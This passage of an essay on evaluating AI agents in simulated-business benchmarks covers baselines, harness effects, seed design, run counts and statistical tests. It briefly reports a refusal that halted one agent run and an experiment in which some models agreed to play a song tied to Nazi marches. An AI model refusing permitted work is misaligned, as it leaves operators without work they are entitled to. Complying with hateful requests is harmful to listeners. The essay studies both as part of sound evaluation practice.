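A final balance is hard to interpret without a reference score. In *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ended with about 14 times its starting stake. Claude Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench ended with 12.6 times its starting cash, and Chen and colleagues put its average on Vending-Bench 2 at about 11 times. These multiples are similar, but a fixed rule reached 15.8 times the starting cash in CEO-Bench, and Epoch AI reports an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could reach about 126 times.

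Comparisons like these need reference players, which are policies or people that run the same simulated firm as the agent.

| Reference player | What it knows | Which seeds to use | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | Nothing | Test seeds | Whether the agent improved on leaving the firm alone |
| Acting at random | The legal actions | Test seeds, with many repeats | Whether the agent's choices beat chance |
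| Fixed rule | Ideally, only what the agent can see | Separate seeds for tuning, then test seeds | Whether a simple routine does as well |
| Optimiser | The hidden state, and perhaps the future | Test seeds, with any tuning done elsewhere | How much room there is for improvement |
| Human experts | What the agent can see | Separate seeds for practice, then test seeds | What skilled people achieve with the same tools |
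| Estimated ceiling | The simulator's equations | None, if it's only a calculation | A rough limit on the score |

Any player that can improve with practice should practise on seeds outside the test. Otherwise, its score partly reflects knowledge of events that the agent hasn't seen before.

### Doing nothing

A simulated firm often keeps trading on its initial settings, so a benchmark's builder has to define what doing nothing means. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight companies compete in one market for 500 days. Each starts with cash and stock worth $516,000, and its score is the change in that total. The do-nothing player never advertises or changes its prices, but the simulator keeps restocking its three products to the initial targets.

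On one seed, Yan and colleagues replaced each model in turn with this player. Six of the eight models did better than it. Claude Sonnet 5 did about $132,000 worse and Doubao Seed 1.8 about $338,000 worse, so their companies would probably have done better if left alone.

A fixed rule beat doing nothing by $99,000 to $145,000 in all eight places. But the rule keeps only a quarter as much stock, and leftover stock is worth little at the end, so some of its lead may come from poor initial settings rather than good management.

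Chen and colleagues don't report results for a do-nothing player on CEO-Bench, though one would be informative. Late in its best run, Fable 5 budgeted $9,310 a week for what appears to be server capacity. A company that paid this amount for 500 days, with no income or other spending, would finish with about $335,000, more than 12 of the 16 models had at the end of their best runs. A do-nothing player would probably finish with even more, because a company with no customers should need much less capacity.

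An idle shop in OutfitterBench could sell its equipment immediately for 397 yuan, the value used in the score, but daily fees would use up its starting cash, so it would finish about 3,000 yuan below its starting value. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost 573 yuan on average, which is about 2,430 yuan better than the idle shop.

One way to use this reference is to rescale the scores:

Rescaled score = (agent − idle) / (reference − idle)

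A score of zero then means the agent did no better than doing nothing, and a score of one means it matched the chosen reference. With OutfitterBench's rule as the reference, DeepSeek scores 0.59 and the best agent, GPT 6.1 Sol, scores 1.35. On the original scale, Sol's gain is 2.3 times the rule's, so the choice of zero point affects how large Sol's lead over the rule looks.

### Acting at random

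A random player is easy to build but takes some care to define. Suppose that each month in EnterpriseArena, a random player closes the books, requests funding from the lender or passes, with equal probability. If a request has a 30% chance of success, the player has a 10% chance of raising money each month and a 92% chance of raising money at least once within two years.

In EnterpriseArena's first version, Llama-3.3-70B raised no money in five runs, and 99.1% of GPT-5.4's actions were passes. A random player could well have outlasted both. If it did, that would suggest that the two agents failed mainly because they didn't act, rather than because they chose bad actions.

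The builder also has to choose a range for the amounts. A player that never asks for more than $1 million would probably go bankrupt. One that asks for up to $500 million might beat every agent, which would expose the weakness in the funding rules described earlier.

### Fixed rules and how to tune them

Chen and colleagues' rule for CEO-Bench fixes the prices of the three plans at $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day on improving the product for a single customer group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to that group. It pauses this spending if cash falls to $100,000, and it adjusts server capacity to recent use. It doesn't negotiate with corporate customers, buy research or use social media.

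The rule finished with $15.76 million. Fable 5's best run finished with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol's with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8's with $2.40 million. The other 13 models finished below the $1 million starting balance even in their best runs, and 25 of the 48 model runs went bankrupt.

The rule had another advantage besides the hidden advertising table described earlier. Chen and colleagues chose it from 24 combinations of settings by running each on seed 42, which they also used to test the models. The best result among that many rules partly reflects luck. Suppose all 24 were equally good and luck moved each result independently, with a standard deviation of $1 million. The best would then finish about $1.95 million above its true average, while the best of three runs by a model would gain only about $0.85 million. The real effect is probably smaller because similar rules share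 much of their luck, but it could still explain part of the rule's $3.1 million lead over Fable 5.

The search also gave the rule the benefit of 24 complete attempts, while each agent started with no experience of the simulation. A builder could reduce this advantage by letting the agent play several practice seeds and keep its notes, or by writing a rule from the agent's prompt alone and never adjusting it.

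Yan and colleagues tuned their rule in CEO Arena on different seeds from those they used to test the models. They compared 24 combinations on seeds 7, 19 and 42, checked the winner on seeds 211, 307 and 401, and tested the models on seeds 11, 29 and 47. The winner gained an average of $72,065 on the tuning seeds and $79,496 on the checking seeds, so there was no sign that it had won the search by luck.

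Even so, this rule lost an average of $47,300 in the main tests. It had faced eight fixed-rule rivals during the search, but faced seven language-model agents in the tests. Having one fewer rival should have helped, since fewer companies shared the same potential demand. The rule most likely lost money because the agents were tougher competitors. When a simulation includes rivals, a builder should tune the rule against the kind it will face, as well as on separate seeds.

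These are the September 2026 results, in thousands of dollars:

| Player | Average change in value | Difference from the rule in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +116.9 | +116.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +98.4 | +131.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +8.0 | +23.3 |
| Fixed rule | −47.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114.5 | +13.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119.8 | −53.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159.3 | −55.0 |
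| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314.4 | −327.0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434.9 | −460.2 |

The right-hand column compares each agent with the rule in the same company, on the same seeds and against the same seven rivals. DeepSeek V4 Flash does slightly better than the rule here, although its overall average is lower. Matching the rivals makes this comparison fairer than comparing averages, but each figure comes from only three pairs of runs, while each average uses 24 results.

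In a shared market, an agent can also beat the rule at its rivals' expense. On average, the seven rivals together finished $221,000 lower when GPT-5.6 Sol took the rule's place, and $350,000 higher when GPT-6 Astra did. Ranking agents by their own profit leaves out their effect on rivals.

Huang and colleagues gave their OutfitterBench rule, Calendar, only the information and tools that agents have. Calendar rents out 12 products at fixed prices and keeps 500 yuan in reserve when restocking. It accepts a booking if the rent exceeds the cleaning cost and the dates don't clash with earlier promises. They set these values by hand and kept them the same on both seeds. Hand-set values can still favour the test seeds if a builder adjusts them after watching test runs, so it's best to fix them before testing.

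The table shows the change in the shop's value in yuan, from the November 2026 paper:

| Player | Seed 42 | Seed 73 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | +2,460 | +2,653 | +2,557 |
| Calendar | +1,104 | +1,135 | +1,120 |
| GPT 6 Luna | +1,237 | +658 | +947 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | +1,198 | +274 | +736 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +610 | +662 | +636 |
| Kimi K3 | +403 | −94 | +155 |
| GLM 5.2 | +120 | −582 | −231 |
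| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −645 | −502 | −573 |

GPT 6.1 Sol was the only model to beat the Calendar rule on both seeds. Opus 5.5 delivered almost twice as many bookings as Calendar, 297 against 157 on average, but created little more than half as much value. Calendar earned less rent than Opus but had lower costs. Opus's shop was busy and profitable, so without Calendar for comparison it might have looked well managed.

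Operations research has formulas for how much stock a shop should hold, and they need little tuning. Suppose an item costs $50, sells for $75 and is worth $30 if it remains unsold. Ordering one too few loses $25 of profit, and ordering one too many loses $20. The shop should therefore order enough to meet all demand with probability 25/(25 + 20), or 56%. If demand before the next delivery is normally distributed with a mean of 100 items and a standard deviation of 20, the shop should have about 103 in stock.

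The formula depends on an accurate demand forecast, and a language model might forecast better when conditions change. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Baek, Fu and colleagues, *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, on how people, language models and operations-research methods complement each other. A builder could add a combined reference player in which the model forecasts demand and the formula sets the order. If this player did better than the model alone, the model would probably be weak at turning forecasts into orders.

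### A player that sees the hidden state

An optimiser that sees the hidden state can show how much of the remaining gap comes from missing information. The average results have a fixed order:

V(agent) ≤ V(best) ≤ V(state) ≤ V(hindsight)

V(best) is the highest average result possible with the agent's information. V(state) is the average result of a perfect player that sees the current state but not the future, and V(hindsight) is that of a perfect player that also knows every future event. V(best) ≤ V(state) ≤ V(hindsight), because a player can ignore extra information.

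In the earlier example of a firm with a 30% chance of being short of cash, a perfect player with a free audit had an expected result of −6.4. A second player, which saw the firm's true condition, had −3. An agent that averages −6.4 has therefore made no mistakes, even though it falls 3.4 short of the second player.

The comparison is even harsher when the reference player knows the future. Suppose a rental shop has one tent and two customers whose dates overlap. One offers 30 yuan for an early trip, and the other offers 50 yuan for a later one. If the shop takes the 30-yuan booking, there's a 30% chance that another customer will later offer 35 yuan for dates after that trip.

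| Choice | Expected income |
|---|---|
| Take the 50-yuan booking | 50 |
| Take the 30-yuan booking and hope for another | 30 + 0.3 × 35 = 40.5 |
| Choose with knowledge of the future | 0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 50 = 54.5 |

The right decision is to take 50, but a player with hindsight averages 54.5. No real player can close this gap, so an evaluator shouldn't count it against the agent.

For a small simulator, a builder can calculate V(state) by working backwards from the final period and finding the best action in each state. A larger simulator may have too many states for this, but the builder can fix all the random events for the test seed and use optimisation software to find the best schedule of actions. The software uses the test seed because the aim is to find the best possible result in that world.

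If the full problem is still too hard to solve, the builder can remove a constraint, such as OutfitterBench's shared cleaning queue. The best score on the easier problem will be at least as high as the true best score, so it's still a valid upper limit. If even a loose limit is only slightly above the fixed rule's score, the simulation leaves little room for a better agent to stand out.

### Estimated ceilings

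Chen and colleagues estimated CEO-Bench's ceiling by calculation instead of playing the simulation. They assumed that the company wins every available customer in all 26 groups, charges the highest price each group will support and keeps everyone through 16 billing dates. This gives $6.69 billion of revenue. Adding the starting cash and subtracting $2.16 billion of costs leaves $4.53 billion. They then multiplied this by 0.49 to allow for lost customers, difficult negotiations and delays, which gives a ceiling of about $2.2 billion.

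No company starting with $1 million could follow this plan. General product development alone costs $40,000 a day, which would use up the cash in 25 days, and the plan also starts $9.2 million of research projects on the first day. The factor of 0.49 is a judgement, so the final figure isn't a guaranteed limit either. Chen and colleagues describe it as an approximate measure of headroom, not a demonstrated strategy. Fable 5's best run reached 0.6% of it and the fixed rule 0.7%, so we can learn very little about either player from these percentages.

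Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 would turn a starting balance of $500 into roughly $63,000 after a year, which is closer to a target for good play. Fable 5 averages about $5,700, or 9% of that. The estimate would be more convincing if such a strategy were written as a program and run, because a calculation can easily miss a late delivery or a week without stock.

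### Human players

In EnterpriseArena's first version (March 2026), the two finance professionals always survived and averaged $152.2 million, while only 16% of runs by the 11 models survived. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged $78.8 million, although it was one of the smallest tested. Five models, including GPT-5.4, never survived.

When Han and colleagues later tested 23 models in four agent frameworks, the average survival rate was almost the same, at 15.4%. That average depends on which models they included, so the similar rates don't show a lack of progress.

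An average of two professionals' results can hide a large difference between them, but readers can recover both results from the published mean and standard deviation. One result is above the mean and the other below it, each by the standard deviation divided by √2. Debt raised has a mean of $76.0 million and a standard deviation of $107.4 million, so one professional borrowed almost nothing and the other borrowed about $152 million. By the same calculation, their scores were about $131 million and $173 million.

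The professionals used very different strategies. EnterpriseArena doesn't subtract debt from the score, and the published averages don't show how much the borrower still owed at the end. If the borrower owed the full $152 million, subtracting it would leave a score of at most about $21 million. The two professionals had probably helped check the simulator.

A crude rule might match the professionals. Suppose the lender requests $50 million of equity every month until three requests succeed, then closes the books every month. If the first request has a 60% chance of success, and each success multiplies the next chance by 0.75, this takes about seven months on average. It would raise about $128 million, close to the professionals' average of $131.1 million in equity. Testing this rule would be easy and useful. If the lender also survived and scored well, the gap between agents and experts would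 seem to come more from agents not asking for money early than from a difference in financial skill.

MerchantBench (Shi et al., July 2026) compares agents with three people who had no experience running an online shop. The people finished with an average of 217,610 yuan in net assets and made 8,311 tool calls, about 11 for each 12-hour window. Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two agent frameworks, and the best combination reached 27.3% of the human average, or about 59,400 yuan. Because the people were beginners, this gap is stronger evidence of a weakness in the agents than the same gap with experts would be.

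In *EcoGym* (May 2026), by contrast, one model outperformed the human experts. Three experts ran the content platform after 15 minutes of practice and averaged 1,404 daily users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1,595, while the other eight models in the results table were below the human average. The experts knew nothing about the platform's equations and took about 45 minutes to finish a run. With more practice, they might have caught up.

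The OPPO AI Agent Team did not test human players in the vending and freelance economies because a run takes 1,500 to 2,000 steps, and people found it hard to concentrate for that long. Human baselines can therefore be skewed towards shorter and simpler tasks. The builder of a long simulation could let people play over several days using their own notes, which is also closer to how managers work.

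A good human baseline would use at least five or six people who didn't help build the simulator. They should have the same information and actions as the agent, practise on separate seeds and receive a reward for a high score. Reporting each person's result would show whether the agent scores below everyone or only below the best player.

### Where the agents stand

| Benchmark and date | Best agent | Reference | Agent's result as a share of the reference |
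|---|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena, March 2026 | Qwen3.5-9B, $78.8 million | Two professionals, $152.2 million | 52% |
| *EcoGym*, content platform, May 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,595 daily users | Three experts, 1,404 | 114% |
| CEO-Bench, mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, $12.63 million in its best run | Rule tuned on the test seed, $15.76 million | 80% |
| Vending-Bench 2, mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5, about $5,700 | Estimate of strong play, $63,000 | 9% |
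| MerchantBench, July 2026 | Best of 16 combinations, about 59,400 yuan | Three beginners, 217,610 yuan | 27% |
| CEO Arena, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, gain of $117,000 | Rule tuned on separate seeds, loss of $47,000 | Not meaningful, as the rule lost money |
| OutfitterBench, November 2026 | GPT 6.1 Sol, gain of 2,557 yuan | Hand-set rule, gain of 1,120 yuan | 228% |

The Vending-Bench 2 row gives the score that Chen and colleagues quoted, which newer models may have passed.

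At least some of the apparent progress in this table, from agents losing to a rule in mid-2026 to beating one by the autumn, comes from differences between the benchmarks' rules and simulations. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was $4.4 million below the rule in its best CEO-Bench run but well above the rule on average in CEO Arena.

Model rankings also change between tasks. Gemini 3 Pro led two of *EcoGym*'s three economies, with a net worth of $11,272 in vending and an income of $2,697 as a freelancer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on the content platform but had a net worth of only $1,844 in vending and an income of $242 as a freelancer. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most of 18 models but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud, and it earned less per tool call than Fable 5.

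GPT-5.6 Sol has the most consistent record across these benchmarks. It finished first in E-Commerce Bench and second in both CEO-Bench and CEO Arena, which suggests that some ability carries over from one simulated business to another. However, it went bankrupt in two of its three CEO-Bench runs.

The September and November results compare agents only with rules and, in CEO Arena, with doing nothing. They show that the best recent agents can beat a simple routine, but not whether those agents have caught up with skilled people. Running GPT 6.1 Sol on MerchantBench, or asking experienced managers to play OutfitterBench, would test this more directly.

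## Running the trials: harness, seeds and number of runs

One GPT-5.6 Sol run on CEO-Bench reached $11.3 million, while two others with the same instructions and world seed went bankrupt around day 190. When results vary this much, an evaluator's choice of harness, seeds and number of runs can decide which model comes out ahead.

### What the agent remembers

A long run produces more text than a model can usefully keep in its context, so the harness has to discard most of it. The three main benchmarks clear the conversation at fixed points and let the agent keep notes.

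| | EnterpriseArena | CEO-Bench | OutfitterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation starts afresh | Every month | Every week | Every day |
| What the agent then sees | Its five latest notes | A memory file that it edits | The handoff it wrote the day before |
| What it has to look up | Older notes, by keyword or tag | Its other files and the company database | Named notes and business records |
| Limit on activity | 20 tool calls a month | None | 200 model responses a day |
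| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Each model's maximum | High for two models, maximum for five |

Chen and colleagues wrote their own harness because two open-source ones, OpenCode and Pi, didn't manage context reliably enough over 500 days. Theirs gives the agent a Linux folder and tools for running commands and reading and editing files.

How notes reach the agent can matter as much as how often the conversation restarts. In OutfitterBench, a handoff appears only on the following morning. If the agent writes a fact only in the day 1 handoff, it has to copy that fact 198 times to still see it on day 200. If the agent has a 1% chance of dropping the fact each time, the fact has a 14% chance of lasting the season. A named note doesn't disappear, but the agent has to think to look it up.

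Notes can also preserve a mistake. Huang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash applied the rule that returned equipment needs cleaning before the next rental. Late in a season, it noticed that it had already confirmed a pickup of some chairs for the day they were due back. It took the confirmation as evidence that same-day reuse was allowed, and recorded this in its notes for the next day. The chairs were still in the cleaning queue when the customer came.

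An evaluator can measure the effect of memory by running the same model on the same seeds with a weekly restart instead of a daily one. If the score barely changes, forgetting probably isn't the main problem.

### Limits, effort and refusals

OutfitterBench's limit of 200 responses a day is loose. The agents averaged between 11 and 16 a day, although some days will have been much busier. A loose limit is usually better, because under a tight one the score depends on an agent's speed as well as the quality of its decisions. The harness also needs a rule for what happens when an agent reaches the limit, and OutfitterBench closes the day automatically.

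Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. In OutfitterBench, GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at high effort and wrote between 2.4 and 2.7 million tokens per run. The other five models ran at maximum effort and wrote between 4.8 and 21.2 million. Sol's lead therefore doesn't come from writing more. Opus placed fourth and might have placed higher at its maximum setting, but these runs didn't test that. Since "high" and "maximum" mean different things at different companies, evaluators should publish token counts as well as settings.

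A harness can also unintentionally improve an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues ask the agent each week to forecast its cash four weeks ahead, and use the forecasts to compare models. The request may make agents plan more. A few runs without the request would show whether it does.

Refusals can also distort results. Chen and colleagues note on the CEO-Bench project page that a refusal stopped one Claude Fable 5 run, and that some requests in the other two went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The $12.6 million result therefore partly reflects a second model's output. The results table lists one Fable 5 bankruptcy, but if that was the run stopped by the refusal, the firm may have had plenty of cash at the time.

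Evaluators should decide how to treat such cases before the trials start. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), which compares harnesses for coding agents, scores attempts that hit a step or time limit but excludes those interrupted by an infrastructure fault. A refusal falls between the two. It seems best to count it as a result, because a customer using the same model would face it too, but to report it separately from bankruptcy.

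### The same model in another harness

Chen and colleagues reran two models in their developers' coding products, Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both took far fewer turns per simulated day than in the minimal harness and did worse. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the products' system prompts, which are written for software engineering.

The evidence about turns is stronger than the evidence about money, because one run gives many observations of how active an agent is but only one final balance. Sol went bankrupt in two of three runs in the minimal harness, so a single bad run in Codex would not be surprising. Chen and colleagues don't say how many runs the comparison includes.

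On coding tasks, the products tend to help. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness. Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in the benchmark's harness, a gap not much larger than the margins of error. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models also did better in Codex than with bare terminal access, with gains ranging from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation, since a prompt that suits coding could easily work badly for an agent acting as chief executive. Keeping Codex and changing only its system prompt would test the idea.

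Much of what looks like a harness effect may be noise. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard coding tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness led consistently, but particular pairs of model and harness did show real effects. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had hit a length limit, and led by 14 points with another.

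*ShellBench* (2026) ran eleven models in five harnesses on everyday tasks and also found that the harness's effect depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 8.2 points lower in Claude Code than its average across harnesses. Models typically stayed within about 1.4 points of their averages in the OpenClaw harness.

A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 did best among 16 models in a minimal terminal harness. This doesn't show that it is the best model for running a company, because another model might gain more from a harness that suits it. However, rankings don't always change with the harness. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research, three models kept the same order in all three harness settings.

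Using one harness for every model is a reasonable default. To support a claim about the models themselves, an evaluator should repeat at least the closest comparisons in a second harness and rerun them in the first to estimate how much of any difference between the harnesses is due to chance.

### Variation in the world and in the agent

Two runs can differ because the simulated worlds differ, or because the agent behaves differently in the same world. Let σ_W be the standard deviation of results between worlds and σ_A the standard deviation between runs in one world. If an evaluator runs an agent R times on each of S seeds, the variance of its average score is

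σ_W²/S + σ_A²/(S × R)

Repeating a seed reduces only the second term. Suppose σ_W is $3 million, σ_A is $4 million and the evaluator can afford six runs.

| Design | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| Six runs on one seed | $3.4 million |
| Three runs on each of two seeds | $2.7 million |
| One run on each of six seeds | $2.0 million |

The CEO-Bench runs all used seed 42, so they show how much an agent's results vary in one world, but not how it would do in others. OutfitterBench ran each model only once in each of two worlds, so a difference between a model's two scores could come from the world or from the agent's own variability.

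One run on each of many seeds gives the most precise average. Repeating a few of those seeds lets the evaluator estimate σ_W and σ_A separately. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends the intraclass correlation for this purpose, which is the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks rather than from the agent's inconsistency. With seeds in place of tasks, it is σ_W²/(σ_W² + σ_A²), or 36% in the example.

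Evaluators can't remove the agent's share of the variation between runs by switching off random sampling. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on 500 coding tasks. The gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero didn't make the runs identical, because the software that serves the models also introduces small differences. Lowering the temperature to zero also cut one model's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

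Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated attempts at a task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and led to different solutions. Their scores stayed within a few points only because each was an average over 500 tasks. A business simulation is more like one very long task, so an early difference can grow over years of simulated time, with no other tasks to average it out.

### Why matched seeds help

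If two agents play the same worlds, the evaluator can subtract one score from the other within each world. A recession that costs both of them $2 million then drops out of the comparison. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is

- √(2 × (3² + 4²)), or $7.1 million, on unrelated seeds
- √(2 × 4²), or $5.7 million, on matched seeds

The evaluator needs 36% fewer runs for the same precision, a saving equal to the intraclass correlation. The saving is smaller if some worlds suit one agent and others suit the other, because subtracting scores doesn't remove that variation. It also depends on the simulator matching random events between the agents' runs, as described earlier.

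OutfitterBench's published results allow a rough version of this calculation. The seven models gained an average of 769 yuan on seed 42 and 438 yuan on seed 73. After removing this average difference between seeds, the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of about 320 yuan. If the noise is about the same for every model, the gap between two models' averages over both seeds also has a standard error of about 320 yuan.

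GPT 6.1 Sol led second-placed GPT 6 Luna by 1,609 yuan, or about five standard errors. That lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small number of runs. Luna, MiMo V2.6 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 finished within 311 yuan of each other, so their order could easily change in new runs. Huang and colleagues warn that the rankings might not be stable under broader sampling.

A rule-based baseline costs almost nothing to run, but it may not predict which worlds are hard for LLM agents. In OutfitterBench, the models did worse on average on seed 73, while the fixed rule did slightly better there.

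### How many runs are enough

In their first results, Han and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B survived four of five runs and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived one of five. They describe the smaller model as significantly better. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good.

Five of the ten runs survived. If the models were equally good, those five survivals could be distributed among the ten runs in 252 equally likely ways. The 9B model has at least four of the survivals in 26 of these ways, and the 397B model does in another 26. A gap at least this large would therefore appear by chance in 52 of 252 cases, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.21, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

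The scores give somewhat stronger evidence than survival does. The published averages and standard deviations imply that each of the 9B model's four surviving firms was worth more than the 397B model's only survivor. Only 12 of the 252 splits would produce a gap in average score at least as large, so the p-value is 0.048. But the 9B model attracted attention because it ranked first of 11, and 11 models make 55 pairs. Testing all 55 at the 5% level could produce two or three "significant" differences even if every model were the same.

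So EnterpriseArena's first version does not establish that the 9B model beats the 397B one, or that the two are equally good. Five runs are too few to reliably detect even a huge difference. If the true survival rates were 80% and 20%, Fisher's test would give a significant result only 38% of the time.

The chance of detecting a real difference is called power, and evaluators often aim for 80%. For true survival rates p₁ and p₂ with average p̄, the number of runs each model needs is roughly

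n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and 0.84 to 80% power.

| True survival rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 10 |
| 20% and 60% | 23 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 30% | 294 |

Fisher's test is stricter than this approximation, so it needs a few more runs, about 91 instead of 82 in the third row. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs, so it helps to decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would matter.

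Comparing models on final value can take fewer runs than comparing them on survival, because final value also distinguishes a good year from a very good one. With matched seeds, the number needed is about 7.85 × (σ_D/Δ)², where Δ is the true gap between two models and σ_D is the standard deviation of the difference between them on the same seed. σ_D is about 450 yuan, based on the OutfitterBench estimate. Confirming a true gap of 311 yuan, the difference between Luna and Opus, would therefore take about 17 seeds, with each model run once per seed.

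Short tasks can need many repeats too. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) examines methods that automatically improve an agent. The median improvement reported in nine papers on such methods was 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a gap of that size takes 5 independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

### The best of three

Ranking models by their best run, as Chen and colleagues do, favors erratic agents. Suppose one agent always finishes with $2 million. Another finishes with $5 million a third of the time and goes bankrupt otherwise, so it averages $1.67 million. Over three runs, the second agent has a 70% chance of at least one success, which would rank it first, and its best result averages $3.5 million. But an owner who could run the company only once would do better on average with the steady agent.

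More runs make the distortion worse. With ten runs each, the erratic agent's best result averages $4.9 million, while the steady agent's is still $2 million. Ranking by best run is also unfair if some models get more attempts than others.

Bjarnason and colleagues suggest reporting both the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds and the chance that all of them do. One coding agent had a success rate of 34.4% on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time.

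Best-of-three scores can also hide the effect of a harness. In *Beyond Final Scores*, changing the harness moved a model's best of three by at most 0.035 but raised one model's average of three by as much as 0.055. The harness mostly affected how consistently the model did well, which a best-of-three score doesn't measure.

The main result should be the average over all runs, because a company's owner can't go back to day 1 after seeing how things turned out. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts it, "One run is one draw." Reporting the best attempt is right for some tasks. For example, a programmer can ask for five versions of a program, test them all and keep the one that works.

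### Paying for enough runs

Cost is the main reason evaluators use so few runs. Chen and colleagues list API fees for the best runs of ten models, ranging from $1.19 for Gemini 3 Flash to $348.49 for Claude Opus 4.8. At the higher price, 82 runs would cost about $28,600. The actual total would be lower, because an agent stops using tokens if its firm goes bankrupt early, but comparing two such models could still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

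When one model is much cheaper to run than the other, the evaluator can give it many more runs, which can roughly halve the number that the expensive model needs. Extra runs of the cheaper model can't reduce that number further, because they don't reduce the uncertainty about the expensive model's results.

Shorter horizons cut the cost of each run but can change what the test measures. GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million partway through CEO-Bench, but its best completed run ended with $33,000, so stopping at the peak would have hidden the later losses. A short version is more useful for screening, such as dropping models that go bankrupt within 100 days. Before relying on it for anything else, an evaluator should check that it ranks a few models in the same order as the full version.

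**Saved states** let an evaluator repeat the part of a run that matters without paying to rerun the rest. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' work, Petersson (2026) describes a radio station run by Gemini that agreed to play a song strongly associated with Nazi marches. To estimate how often this would happen, Andon Labs copied the station with its real history and repeated the request 25 times with each of several models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash a little over half the time. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, although zero in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

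The same method would work for the lender. An evaluator could save the simulation in a month when cash has begun to fall, then run 25 continuations of 12 months each. This would take 300 simulated months, just over two full runs, and give 25 observations of whether the agent raises money in time. Each continuation should have its own random events, and every agent should face the same 25 sets of events.

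Results from a saved state would apply only to that situation, and the agent would inherit another player's notes and debts. Using saved states from several players would reduce this problem. Full runs are still necessary, because a good agent might never let the firm get into such trouble.

**Sequential testing** means stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best-known method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent's survival rate is 40% or only 20%. The procedure is:

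1. Start with a value of 1.
2. Double it after each survival, because survival is twice as likely at 40%.
3. Multiply it by 0.75 after each bankruptcy, because bankruptcy is three quarters as likely (60% against 80%).
4. Stop and conclude 40% if the value reaches 16, or 20% if it falls to 0.21.

These limits allow about a 5% chance of concluding that the survival rate is 40% when it is 20%, and a 20% chance of the opposite error. Four survivals in a row at the start are enough to stop the test, and so are six bankruptcies. On average, the test takes about 15 runs if the true rate is 20% and 18 if it is 40%, while a fixed-length test would need 29. Comparing two agents takes more runs than comparing one with a fixed standard, but stopping early saves money there too.

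The evaluator has to set the stopping limits before the first run. Applying an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches of runs, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

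## Finding out why a run failed

More trials give a better estimate of how often an agent goes bankrupt, but they don't show which decisions caused the bankruptcies. The cause usually comes earlier than the last decision before insolvency. For example, Qwen3.5-397B was right to ask for money when it had $261,000 left, but it had made its mistakes in the months before.

### Locating the first costly error

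An evaluator can ask the four questions below about a decision, in order. The log contains evidence for each question, and each has a matching test in which the evaluator reloads a saved state, changes one thing and lets the agent continue.

| Question | Evidence in the log | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent look? | How old its newest figures were when it decided | Show it the correct figures for free |
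| Did it understand? | Its stated view of the firm, compared with the true state | Tell it the right conclusion, such as "cash will last four months" |
| Did it act in time? | Months of cash left when it acted, compared with the delay | Make the same request several months earlier |
| Did it act at the right size? | The amount requested, compared with the shortfall | Make a larger request on the same date |

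The first change that reliably rescues the firm across many continuations is a good indication of what went wrong. One continuation isn't enough, because the firm could survive by luck.

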